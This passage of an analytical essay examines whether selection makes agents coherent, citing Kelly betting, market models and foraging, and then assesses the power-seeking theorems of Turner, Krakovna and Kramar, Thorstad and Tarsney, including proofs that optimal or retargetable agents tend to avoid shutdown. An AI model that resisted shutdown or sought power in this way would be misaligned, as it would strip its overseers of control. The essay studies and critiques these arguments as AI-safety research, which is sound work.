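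Critics objected to the claim that the market alone made trading efficient. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the ban on losses is a property of the traders, not the market. A market can stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, but it can't stop her from paying more than a good is worth to her, because only she knows that value. Programs without the ban traded inefficiently. Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute that prices converged, since the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for humans. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the programs' average price can miss the equilibrium by a predictable amount when supply and demand are asymmetric. A replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, traced the original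 results to an unnoticed assumption about the market's procedure.

The efficiency result survives most of this, but it is due partly to the auction and partly to the traders avoiding losing trades. In an outer loop, something outside the candidates can prevent those trades. The designers of a simulated market know each program's costs and values because they assigned them, so their test harness can reject every losing trade. Random programs would then trade efficiently without having any preferences.

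Neither Becker's households nor these auctions involve selection. Nobody removes the bad shoppers or copies the good traders, and the programs stay as random as they were at the start. Constraints produced all the order, which appears in the aggregate. To test whether selection makes individuals coherent, we need models in which some individuals grow and others shrink.

### What survival rewards

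Suppose a gambler can bet any part of their wealth in each round, at even odds, on an event with a 60% chance. Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, because each round multiplies it by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on average. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing. After ten rounds, the gambler has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times their original wealth and a 99.4% chance of having none.

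John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 what to do instead. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* each round, wealth grows in the long run at the rate

*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

The growth rate is highest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2 and a rate of about 0.020, or 2% a round. A gambler who stakes this fraction and wins 60 rounds out of 100 ends with 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 times the original wealth. Staking 40% shrinks wealth by about 0.2% a round, even though every bet is favourable.

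Lawrence Blume and David Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) models this kind of growth in a market where traders bet on which state of the world will occur and their bets set the prices. Suppose one trader splits their money 60:40 between two states, another splits it 90:10, and both reinvest the same share of their wealth. The first trader's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.9 when the first state occurs and by 0.4/0.1 when the second does. The prices cancel out because both traders face the same ones. If the true chances are 60% and 40%, the first trader's relative wealth grows by more than a third per round in the long run, and the second trader's share of the market shrinks towards zero.

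The winning rule in such a market is to bet in proportion to the true probabilities, as Kelly's gambler does. At even odds, staking 20% on the favourite has the same result as splitting everything 60:40 between the two outcomes. A trader could follow this rule by maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, or out of unthinking habit. Blume and Easley concluded that rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to survive. A trader who reinvests more can also outlast one who bets better.

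Their later paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), gives a result more favourable to rationality. If traders can insure against every state of the world and are equally patient, those with correct beliefs survive and those with wrong beliefs disappear, whatever their attitude to risk. This can fail if some kinds of insurance are missing. But all the traders in these results maximize expected utility from the start, so the market selects only among their beliefs and has no incoherent traders to eliminate.

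The gambler who stakes everything is also coherent. They maximize expected wealth, satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and never fall for a money pump. Selection by growth eliminates them despite their coherence, because here it selects against their particular utility function.

### When a whole type shares its luck

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo applied similar mathematics to reproduction in *The Origin of Behavior* (2011). Suppose animals must nest either in a valley or on a plateau. Each season has a 60% chance of being sunny, in which case nests in the valley produce three offspring each and nests on the plateau produce none. Otherwise it rains, the valley floods, and the numbers are reversed. Every animal faces the same weather, and offspring inherit their parent's way of choosing.

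An animal that wants the most offspring should always choose the valley, which gives it 1.8 on average. But a type that always does this dies out in the first rainy season. If each member of a type instead chooses the valley with probability 0.6, about 60% of a large population nests there, so the type grows by a factor of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 in sunny seasons and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 in rainy ones. Its long-run growth factor is 1.8^0.6 × 1.2^0.4, or about 1.53 per season, which is the highest any mixture can reach. A type that tossed a fair coin would grow by a factor of 1.5 every season, so its share of the total would shrink toward zero.

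Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching and usually regard it as a mistake. When people guess which of two lights will come on, many choose each light about as often as it comes on, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the more frequent one. Brennan and Lo offer their model to explain how this habit could have evolved.

The matching animal looks irrational on its own. It picks the right place only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), when it could be right 60% of the time. If it also strictly preferred its random choice to either certain one, it would violate expected utility theory, because a mixture of two options can't be better than both. The type as a whole is easier to describe as coherent, since it behaves as if it maximized the logarithm of its growth, although nothing in the population represents that aim or makes choices to achieve it.

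The result depends on all the animals sharing the same weather. If each animal had its own independent 60% chance of sun, about 60% of the valley nests would succeed every season. The type that always chose the valley would grow by a factor of 1.8 every season and the matching type by only 3 × 0.52 = 1.56, so selection would favour the behaviour that looks rational for the individual.

### Efficient choices that go in circles

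Selection can even favour intransitive choices. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed this in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (2007). In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston obtained a similar result for an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain. They argue that this happens because the food an animal sees now can indicate what it will find soon.

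A made-up forager shows how this can happen. It finds two of the following foods at a time and can eat only one.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 7 |

While the forager eats, it gives up the energy it could have found elsewhere in that time. Suppose A and B, like B and C, appear together only in rich patches, where the forager could gain 1.2 units of energy a minute. There A is worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, B 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, and C 7 − 8.4 = −1.4, so the forager should choose A over B and B over C. But suppose A and C appear together only in poor patches, where the forager could gain 0.5 units a minute. There A is worth 1.5 and C is worth 3.5, so it should choose C over A.

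The forager's choices go in a circle, and it would gain less energy if they didn't. They would become transitive if we counted "A in a rich patch" and "A in a poor patch" as different outcomes, but the same kind of redescription lets any behaviour maximize something. Under either description, if an experimenter presents A and C in a rich patch, the forager will take C and lose energy. This is because evolution fitted its choices to the patches where its ancestors fed, without experimenters.

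### What a scoring rule selects

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects selection to have a more uniform effect. In a passage that opens the post *Agency and Coherence*, he argues that when an outer optimizer trains a system out of money-pump losses, the system's parts become locally consistent, and that this local consistency adds up to an imperfect version of expected-utility maximization. The post, which its author labels "spitballing", describes hypothetical replicators with random reflexes. Some go in circles and undo their own work. Others never double back, so they reach useful situations more reliably and leave more copies.

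This account is reasonable if consistency takes no extra resources, but a comment on the post gives a counterexample in which it takes extra time. A coherent agent takes 1 unit of time per step. Its rival takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move in 1% of its steps. The rival's chance of getting through *d* steps without a mistake is 0.99^*d*, which stays above one half until *d* reaches 69. On shorter tasks the rival will therefore usually finish first, and a loop that rewards speed will usually keep it.

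The way a loop combines scores can matter just as much. Suppose it tests two betting programs on 1,000 independent runs of Kelly's game, with ten rounds in each run, and ranks them by average final wealth. The first program stakes everything each round, and the second stakes 20%. The first has an expected score of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, because around six of its runs end with 1,024 and the rest with nothing. The second has an expected score of 1.04¹⁰, or about 1.5. The loop will almost certainly keep the first program, even though it goes broke in more than 99% of its runs. If the loop ranked them by median wealth instead, it would keep the second.

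Copying can reverse the ranking without any change to the programs. Suppose the loop puts every program through the same sequence of bets and, after each round, gives each one a number of copies proportional to its wealth. The program that stakes everything loses all its copies the first time the bet fails, just as the valley-nesting type dies out in the rain. If each copy instead faced its own independent bets, that program's population would grow by about 20% a round and overtake the cautious one's. To know what their loop favours, designers therefore need to check whether candidates' bets succeed or fail together, and whether gains compound from one round to the next.

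Neither averaging nor copying acts directly on a flaw that the tests never expose, such as cyclic preferences that no offer reveals. Other agents could expose such flaws. *Agency and Coherence* points out that an unthinking environment exploits incoherence only by chance, whereas coherent competitors would seek out incoherent agents to exploit. Most machine-learning models train alone, so they face weaker pressure towards coherence, though the post suggests that even this would add up with enough training.

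Competition doesn't always reward the most sophisticated agent, however. *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008) describes a Santa Fe Institute tournament in which more than 30 trading programs competed for $10,000 in prizes. The winner, Kaplan's Sniper, waited until bids and offers were close together, an offer fell below the previous period's lowest price, or trading was about to end. It then took the deal if the profit was large enough. It beat programs that explicitly optimized, predicted prices or learned. But it relied on others to do the bargaining, and it performed badly against copies of itself. A selection loop that kept copying the winner into the same market would therefore erode the advantage it was selecting for.

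### Are trained models becoming more coherent?

These models show that selection could make behaviour either more or less coherent. Recent measurements of trained language models disagree, partly because they use different definitions of coherence.

The best evidence for rising coherence comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or an event happening in the world, and fitted a utility to each outcome. A single set of utilities fitted the choices of more capable models better. Those choices also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, cycles fell below 1% of the triples tested. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their outcomes.

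Those models had to pick one of the two outcomes, so the test could not reveal a preferential gap. The researchers also averaged answers across both orders of each pair, which hid some inconsistency. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that the preferences leading models express can change considerably with the format of the question. A model's answers may thus fit one utility function in one format and a different one in another.

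In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues ran the same task many times and divided a model's error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. They defined incoherence as the share of error due to variance, so a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have high bias and low incoherence. Across all the tasks and frontier models they tested, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often just as incoherent as smaller models or more so.

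That measure can rise while a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is 25%. A larger model with 0.06 of each has an incoherence of 50%, but its total error is 0.12 rather than 0.40, and its behaviour varies less. The result is therefore good evidence about what kind of mistakes remain, but weaker evidence that capable models behave more erratically overall.

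*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long tasks, giving them the plan and the knowledge they needed so that they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models got through many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell as tasks went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger size alone did not fix this, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. This is in some tension with the finding that longer reasoning goes with less coherent failures, although one study counts correct steps and the other breaks down the errors.

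All four studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems may behave differently. None of them held a model fixed and varied only how strongly training selected for score, so they can't show that selection caused the trends they found. The consistent preferences in *Utility Engineering*, for example, could come from imitating human writing, in which people mostly prefer more money and fewer deaths.

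## What do the power-seeking theorems prove about optimal agents?

Some researchers expect advanced AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Others suspect them of projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify this dispute with mathematics. They model an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which resembles a one-player board game with a finite number of states (positions) and actions (moves). The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state.

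The agent collects reward as it moves, and a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its full value, where γ is the discount rate. If γ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for less than 0.1% of its full value, and if γ is 0.99, it counts for about 90%. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

### Power as average achievable value

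Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function, V(*s*) is the most reward an agent starting in state *s* can expect to collect under R, and E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

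Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever always gets the same reward, so the state's power is 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can settle in either of two states, it picks the better one, so power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, power is 3/4, and with a hundred it is about 0.99. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

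### Pac-Man and the ghost

The main argument works by counting reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with a simplified game of Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can get a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
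|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six orders make survival best, and this doesn't depend on the particular utility values. Whenever death is the best outcome, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each utility function that favours death therefore has two partners that favour survival, and no two death-favouring functions share a partner. With *n* ways to survive instead of two, the same argument gives *n* partners, so survival is best in at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the orders in which death and survival don't tie for best.

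A reward function's orbit is the set of variants obtained by shuffling its values among the states. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour one action over another, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many variants favour the first action as favour the second. They point out that this count gives every variant equal weight, although people might be more likely to specify some variants than others. For example, a company that wants its robot vacuum cleaner to switch off when the floor is clean will try to write a reward function that favours switching off, however many of its variants favour something else.

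Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes further, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The earlier paper states that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. That is the safer reading, because counting possible objectives does not predict which ones people will choose or training will produce.

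### The conditions behind the result

Outside a game with three outcomes, counting reward functions needs some symmetry in the environment. Suppose an agent can enter a room on the left or a larger one on the right. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions favour going right if the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left, meaning that relabelling the states could match every path on the left to one on the right. This holds at any discount rate, but exact copies are hard to find. The result no longer applies if the room on the left also has a winding passage with no counterpart on the right, even if the right has more places to end up.

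The result covers many more environments if the agent is far-sighted. As γ approaches 1, the agent cares almost entirely about its long-run average reward, so the route matters much less than the places where it can stay. Suppose an agent can either shut down immediately or take a corridor to any of 100 rooms. It can't stop in the corridor, but it can stay in any room forever, and all the rewards are different. An agent with γ = 0 looks only at the next state, so it compares shutdown with the corridor, and each is better in half of the orbit. A far-sighted agent compares shutdown with the best of the 100 rooms, so it avoids shutdown in 100/101 of the orbit, or about 99%.

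In this argument, shutdown is just one of many states a robot could stay in forever, and its resemblance to death is irrelevant. The same theorem implies that a far-sighted robot tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, because there are so many other places to be. The robot can still pass through the centre, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

Even a far-sighted agent doesn't always head for the state with the most power. Suppose a robot can settle at a depot or at either of two workshops in a town. It can drive straight to the town, or go to the depot first and then either stay or continue to the town. The robot has more power at the depot, because it can still choose among three places to settle rather than two. But if each place is equally likely to be the best, a workshop will be best two times out of three, and in those cases the robot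 should drive straight to the town. Turner and colleagues give an example with this structure to show that seeking power can be a detour.

The theorems also assume that the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. An optimal agent can have power that no real agent could use. For example, there is a policy under which someone buys the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that they have the power to win the lottery. In a more formal example, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach two outcomes, or right, where it can easily reach one. The right also has two more outcomes, but reaching each requires one exact action out of 10^(10^10). An optimal agent has more power on the right, while an agent that has to explore by trial and error has more on the left, because it will almost certainly never find those two actions.

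Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state, but they expect their main conclusions to generalize. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. They also warn that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a policy that tries to maximize its training reward. Reward changes the network during training, but in a new situation the network may pursue something other than reward, or may not have anything we would call a goal.

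### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, prove a similar result without assuming that the agent optimizes the reward its designers chose. They assume that training gives it some goal, which they treat as a reward function, and that its behaviour during training is optimal for that goal. Usually the same behaviour is optimal for many goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

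Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training. It can either shut down or do something else. They count the reward for shutting down only once, whereas the agent can visit some other states again and again. Let *V* be the expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted. If the agent first arrives on the fourth step and returns every three steps, then

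*V* = γ³ + γ⁶ + γ⁹ + … = γ³/(1 − γ³),

which is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.79.

If *V* is more than 1 but the agent still prefers to shut down, shutdown must have a higher reward than the state the agent could revisit. If we swap the two rewards, the agent no longer shuts down, because it can collect the higher reward more than once by staying active. Each revisitable state gives a different swap, so with *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown (90% if *n* is 9).

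The swap changes rewards only in states that the agent never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar treat the new goal as equally compatible with training. That may not hold if the agent could have reached those states during training, because a large reward in one of them could have made going there optimal.

Krakovna and Kramar state their other assumptions, including that rewards cannot be negative. Without this assumption, an agent that loses something in every state may do best to shut down and lose it only once. They also assume that training picks a goal at random, with equal probability, from all those that fit. This seems unrealistic even in CoinRun, where the agent went to the end of the level and not to some arbitrary place. The theorem shows that good behaviour in training is consistent with many goals that favour avoiding shutdown, but not that real training is likely to produce one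 of them. It applies only to an agent that has learned a goal and pursues it optimally.

### How much follows about risk?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not support the claim that AI will disempower humanity. Power may help with many goals, but an agent with several goals won't necessarily pursue it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophic risk requires a much stronger claim than a general interest in power, namely that many intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

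Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to harm anyone. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent with a harmful goal harder to stop, but the theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to have such a goal. An agent whose only goal is to save whales would also seek power in the formula's sense, since power there just means being well placed to achieve one's goals.

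He also objects to how the theorem counts states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. In the example with 100 rooms, a Dreamland with 900 states would contain the best state in 90% of the orbit, so a far-sighted agent would usually go there. If this would work on real agents, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would care little which sheep it was counting, we shouldn't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

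The objection succeeds if the fractions are read as probabilities, because they depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world and on treating each division as something the agent could value separately. A defender of the theorem could still reply that, however the world is divided, there is more for an agent to care about in it than in a switched-off computer, but shuffling rewards cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what agents are likely to value.

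Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values reveals much about how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way, and adding more crimes to the list would not make this outcome much more likely. He thinks a superintelligent agent could similarly learn, even from imperfect training, that it is better to shut down than to disempower humanity. This last step is less convincing than the rest, because Thorstad's upbringing is weak evidence about how AI training generalizes, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns the situations where the training data don't determine the agent's values.

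### Power without a reward at every step

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper by defending a more general claim. He drops Markov decision processes and assumes only that an agent facing a finite series of choices maximizes the expected utility of the final outcome, and that its utility function is random. Random here means that the function favours no outcome in advance, could take any form, and is not indifferent between all outcomes.

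On Tarsney's simplest definition, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it could bring about everything it could in the other, and something else as well. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful situation. This supports the idea that agents will try to survive, since a living agent can usually bring about what would happen if it were dead by doing nothing. If the extra power improves the agent's prospects for every goal it might have, as money might, the agent will choose the more powerful situation with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk to get there.

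These results are nearly true by definition, and Tarsney admits that real options rarely meet their conditions. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

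| The agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that finds all but one outcome acceptable wants to avoid that outcome, while an agent that finds only one acceptable wants a better chance of getting it. We can't say which situation agents will tend to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

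Tarsney thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is much stronger if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want this unless they already expected a very good outcome or had too much to lose by trying. But if future AI systems operate in a world with many powerful actors, as people do now, seeking power will often be risky and require giving up other things. Instrumental convergence may then predict little about their behaviour.

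Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both can be right, because Tarsney defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, while Thorstad denies that this is enough to predict a catastrophe. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, or that gaining power has to mean taking it from people. In his example, a group of friends who would each accept anyone's choice of pizza all have absolute power over the toppings. His version is more general because it does not require rewards at every step, but it still assumes an expected-utility maximizer, and he is sceptical of the money-pump arguments for expecting one.

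### Where goalless outputs break the assumptions

The scheduling formula that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres doesn't satisfy the assumptions of any of these theorems. It has no reward function or utility function over the future, so it has no values to shuffle. It also never chooses between shutting down and staying active, and it would score machines the same way if Google planned to delete it the next day. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't apply because the formula has no learned goal that could carry over to a new situation.

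The loop around the formula does have an objective, the evaluator's score, but it isn't an optimal agent because it can only choose among the candidates its generator proposes. Its designers also pick the evaluator for a purpose, so counting all possible evaluators equally would not show which one they are likely to use. And if the evaluator scores only what happens during a short test, the loop lacks the far-sightedness under which the theorem applies most broadly.

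A selected candidate could still be an agent with a learned goal, and Krakovna and Kramar's result could apply to it. The Pac-Man count doesn't require an agent. It works for any procedure that switches its choice from death to a fruit when someone swaps their scores. A loop that ranks candidates by score may respond to such a swap even if none of its candidates has a goal.

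## Do the theorems extend to procedures that only select?

Turner and Tadepalli could drop the assumption of optimality from the theorems of Turner and colleagues because the counting argument requires only retargetability. A procedure is retargetable if shuffling its input redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. This is true of an optimal agent, and also of a procedure that draws two options at random and keeps the better one.

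### The counting proof

Suppose a procedure takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and can produce outcomes from two sets, A and B. Let *f*(A | θ) be the probability that it produces an outcome in A given θ, and define *f*(B | θ) likewise. As before, the orbit of θ is the set of its permuted versions, such as the six orders of utilities in the Pac-Man game.

The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single permutation φ such that, whenever *f*(A | θ) > *f*(B | θ), applying φ to θ reverses the inequality. At least as many members of each orbit then favour B as favour A, because φ maps each parameter that favours A to its own parameter that favours B.

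The stronger version, *n*-fold retargetability, uses *n* permutations for each orbit. Each permutation must turn every parameter that favours A into one that favours B, and the procedure must accept the new parameter as an input. Two different permutations must never produce the same parameter, even when applied to different starting parameters. Under these conditions, every orbit has at least *n* times as many members that favour B as favour A (Theorem 3.6 of the paper).

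To prove it, suppose *k* members of an orbit favour A. The first permutation maps these to *k* distinct members that favour B, since a permutation never sends two parameters to the same place. The second permutation gives another *k*, and so on. These groups don't overlap, so at least *nk* members favour B. In the Pac-Man game, *k* is 2 and there are two permutations, one for each fruit, which gives the four orders that favour survival.

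The proof fails if the groups overlap. Turner and Tadepalli give an example equivalent to this one. The ghost (death), the cherry and the apple have utilities 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and a rule picks death whenever that order is exactly one swap away from 1, 2, 3. Whenever the rule picks death, swapping death's utility with either fruit's makes it pick survival. But the rule picks death in three of the six orders, because both swaps lead to the same three orders that favour survival.

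The parameter can be something other than a reward function. Another rule in the paper takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers leads to survival, so the rule is retargetable in five ways even though it uses no utilities.

### From the agent to the process that produces it

Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the process that trains a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. For each θ, the training process produces different policies with different probabilities. Each policy leads to certain outcomes when it runs in its environment. These two steps determine the probability of every outcome for each θ, which is all the theorem requires. The policy doesn't have to represent θ or want anything.

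An outer loop fits the same description. The parameter is the evaluator's scoring rule, the loop returns a candidate, and running that candidate produces an outcome. Suppose the candidates are three scripts. One switches a server off, one backs up its files, and one rebuilds its search index. The loop draws two scripts at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeps the one with the higher score.

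There are nine equally likely pairs of draws. Five of them contain the top-ranked script, so it wins with probability 5/9. The middle script wins with probability 3/9, and the bottom one wins only if the loop draws it twice, which has probability 1/9.

| Rank of the switch-off script | Server goes off | Server stays on |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Middle | 3/9 | 6/9 |
| Bottom | 1/9 | 8/9 |

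Each rank occurs in two of the six possible orders, so the server is more likely to stay on than to go off in four of the six orders. The count is the same for an optimal Pac-Man player. But no script has the goal of keeping the server on, and the loop only compares two numbers.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for best-of-*n* when each draw is equally likely to produce any option. A language model doesn't sample its outputs that evenly, so using one as the generator can change the count.

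Stronger selection gives the scoring rule more influence. Suppose there are ten scripts and only one switches the server off. With two draws, that script wins only 19% of the time even if it has the highest score (1 − 0.9²), so the server is more likely to stay on under every order of scores. With seven draws, the script wins 52% of the time if it has the highest score, so the server is more likely to be switched off in the tenth of orders where that script ranks first.

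### Which procedures qualify?

The paper covers several other decision rules. A satisficer picks at random among the options that are good enough. A Boltzmann-rational procedure can pick any option, with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's utility. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a starting distribution, which must be uniform for this result to hold. The table applies these rules to three outcomes, one of which is death, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

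| Procedure | Chance of death if it ranks top | If middle | If bottom | Orders that favour survival | Orders that favour death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 2 |
| Pick the worst | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 | 2 |
| Boltzmann (temperature 1) | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 4 | 2 |
| Satisficer (at least 3) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| Quantilizer (top half) | 67% | 33% | 0% | 4 | 2 |
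| Best of two draws | 56% | 33% | 11% | 4 | 2 |
| Pick at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6 | 0 |

The satisficer is equally likely to choose death or survival in the other four orders. A procedure that picks the worst outcome survives as often as one that picks the best, because death is the worst outcome in two of the six orders and the best in two.

Every row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, because the procedure always picks one of the three ranks. Averaged over all six orders, each procedure therefore chooses death exactly one time in three. A uniformly random choice has the same tendency to survive, because two of the three outcomes involve survival, so selection pressure doesn't produce that tendency. Selection only determines how much the result depends on the order of scores.

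Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. Such a procedure ignores labels, so if two outcomes swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being chosen. The result requires that the larger set contain *n* copies of the smaller one, and that swapping the smaller set with any copy leave the overall menu of options unchanged. It also covers mixtures of procedures, so a system that tosses a coin to decide whether to act as a satisficer or a Boltzmann-rational agent has the same tendency.

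A rule that always picks death is not retargetable, since no parameter changes what it does. Turner also excludes imitation, because a system that learns to copy demonstrations has no utility function to shuffle and will favour whatever the demonstrators did. But this exclusion depends on which parameter we consider, since anyone who can replace the demonstrations can redirect the system. Imitation therefore avoids this argument only if the people who supply the demonstrations choose them well.

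### Leaving the first room

The paper's main case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, avoids traps and collects items. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether a player would tend to leave the first room.

The argument begins with an ideal player that can reach any possible screen by step 1,000 and picks the one with the highest reward. Leaving the room makes many more screens possible, because the player can then be in other rooms with other items and scores. If 50 screens were possible for a player who stays and 5,000 for one who leaves, at least 100 times as many reward functions in each orbit would favour leaving as staying.

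Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a reward function that gives every screen its own arbitrary number would look like random noise to a person, so they also consider rewards that depend only on the player's items, such as 5 points for a key and 2 for a sword. A player who stays can finish with the key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. They show that if all four items have positive values, at least three times as many arrangements of those values lead the ideal player to leave as to stay.

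Real learning algorithms don't know in advance how to reach every screen. DQN, an algorithm published in 2015 that learned to play many Atari games, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, so it never picked up the first key. Turner and Tadepalli infer from this score that changing the items' values would not change the policy DQN learns, because it would receive zero reward at every step whether the key was worth 5 points or 500. DQN is therefore not retargetable away from the first room.

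Suppose a better algorithm can explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If it learns to stay with the key when the key is worth 5 and the sword 2, swapping those values will make it learn to fetch the sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores this game much better, should be retargetable over even more outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that this is true in general, and that algorithms often impress people because their users can direct them to many different results. The example directly supports a narrower point, that a reward can't steer a search towards something the search never finds. Similarly, even if an evaluator would give a certain kind of program a very high score, that has no effect until the generator proposes one.

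### Proofs and guesses about training

The paper does include a proof for one simple learning process. A learner has 100 trials to find the most rewarding of five actions. It usually repeats the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε it tries one of the others. The chance that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.6% if ε is 0.2. The learner therefore almost always ends up with the best action, and swapping that action's reward with another's changes which action is best. For any given action, at least four times as many reward functions in each orbit lead the learner to one of the other four actions as to that one.

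For more complicated training, Turner proposed a criterion that researchers could check by experiment. Suppose the set B contains several copies of A. For each reward function and each copy, we swap the rewards so that the copy takes A's place, and train again. The criterion is that training now leads to the copy at least as often as it led to A before the swap. If this holds for every reward function in a set that is closed under such swaps, training on most of those functions will produce policies that end up in B. For example, if a simulated robot learns to run right when the reward is for moving right, it should learn to run left just as well when the reward is for moving left.

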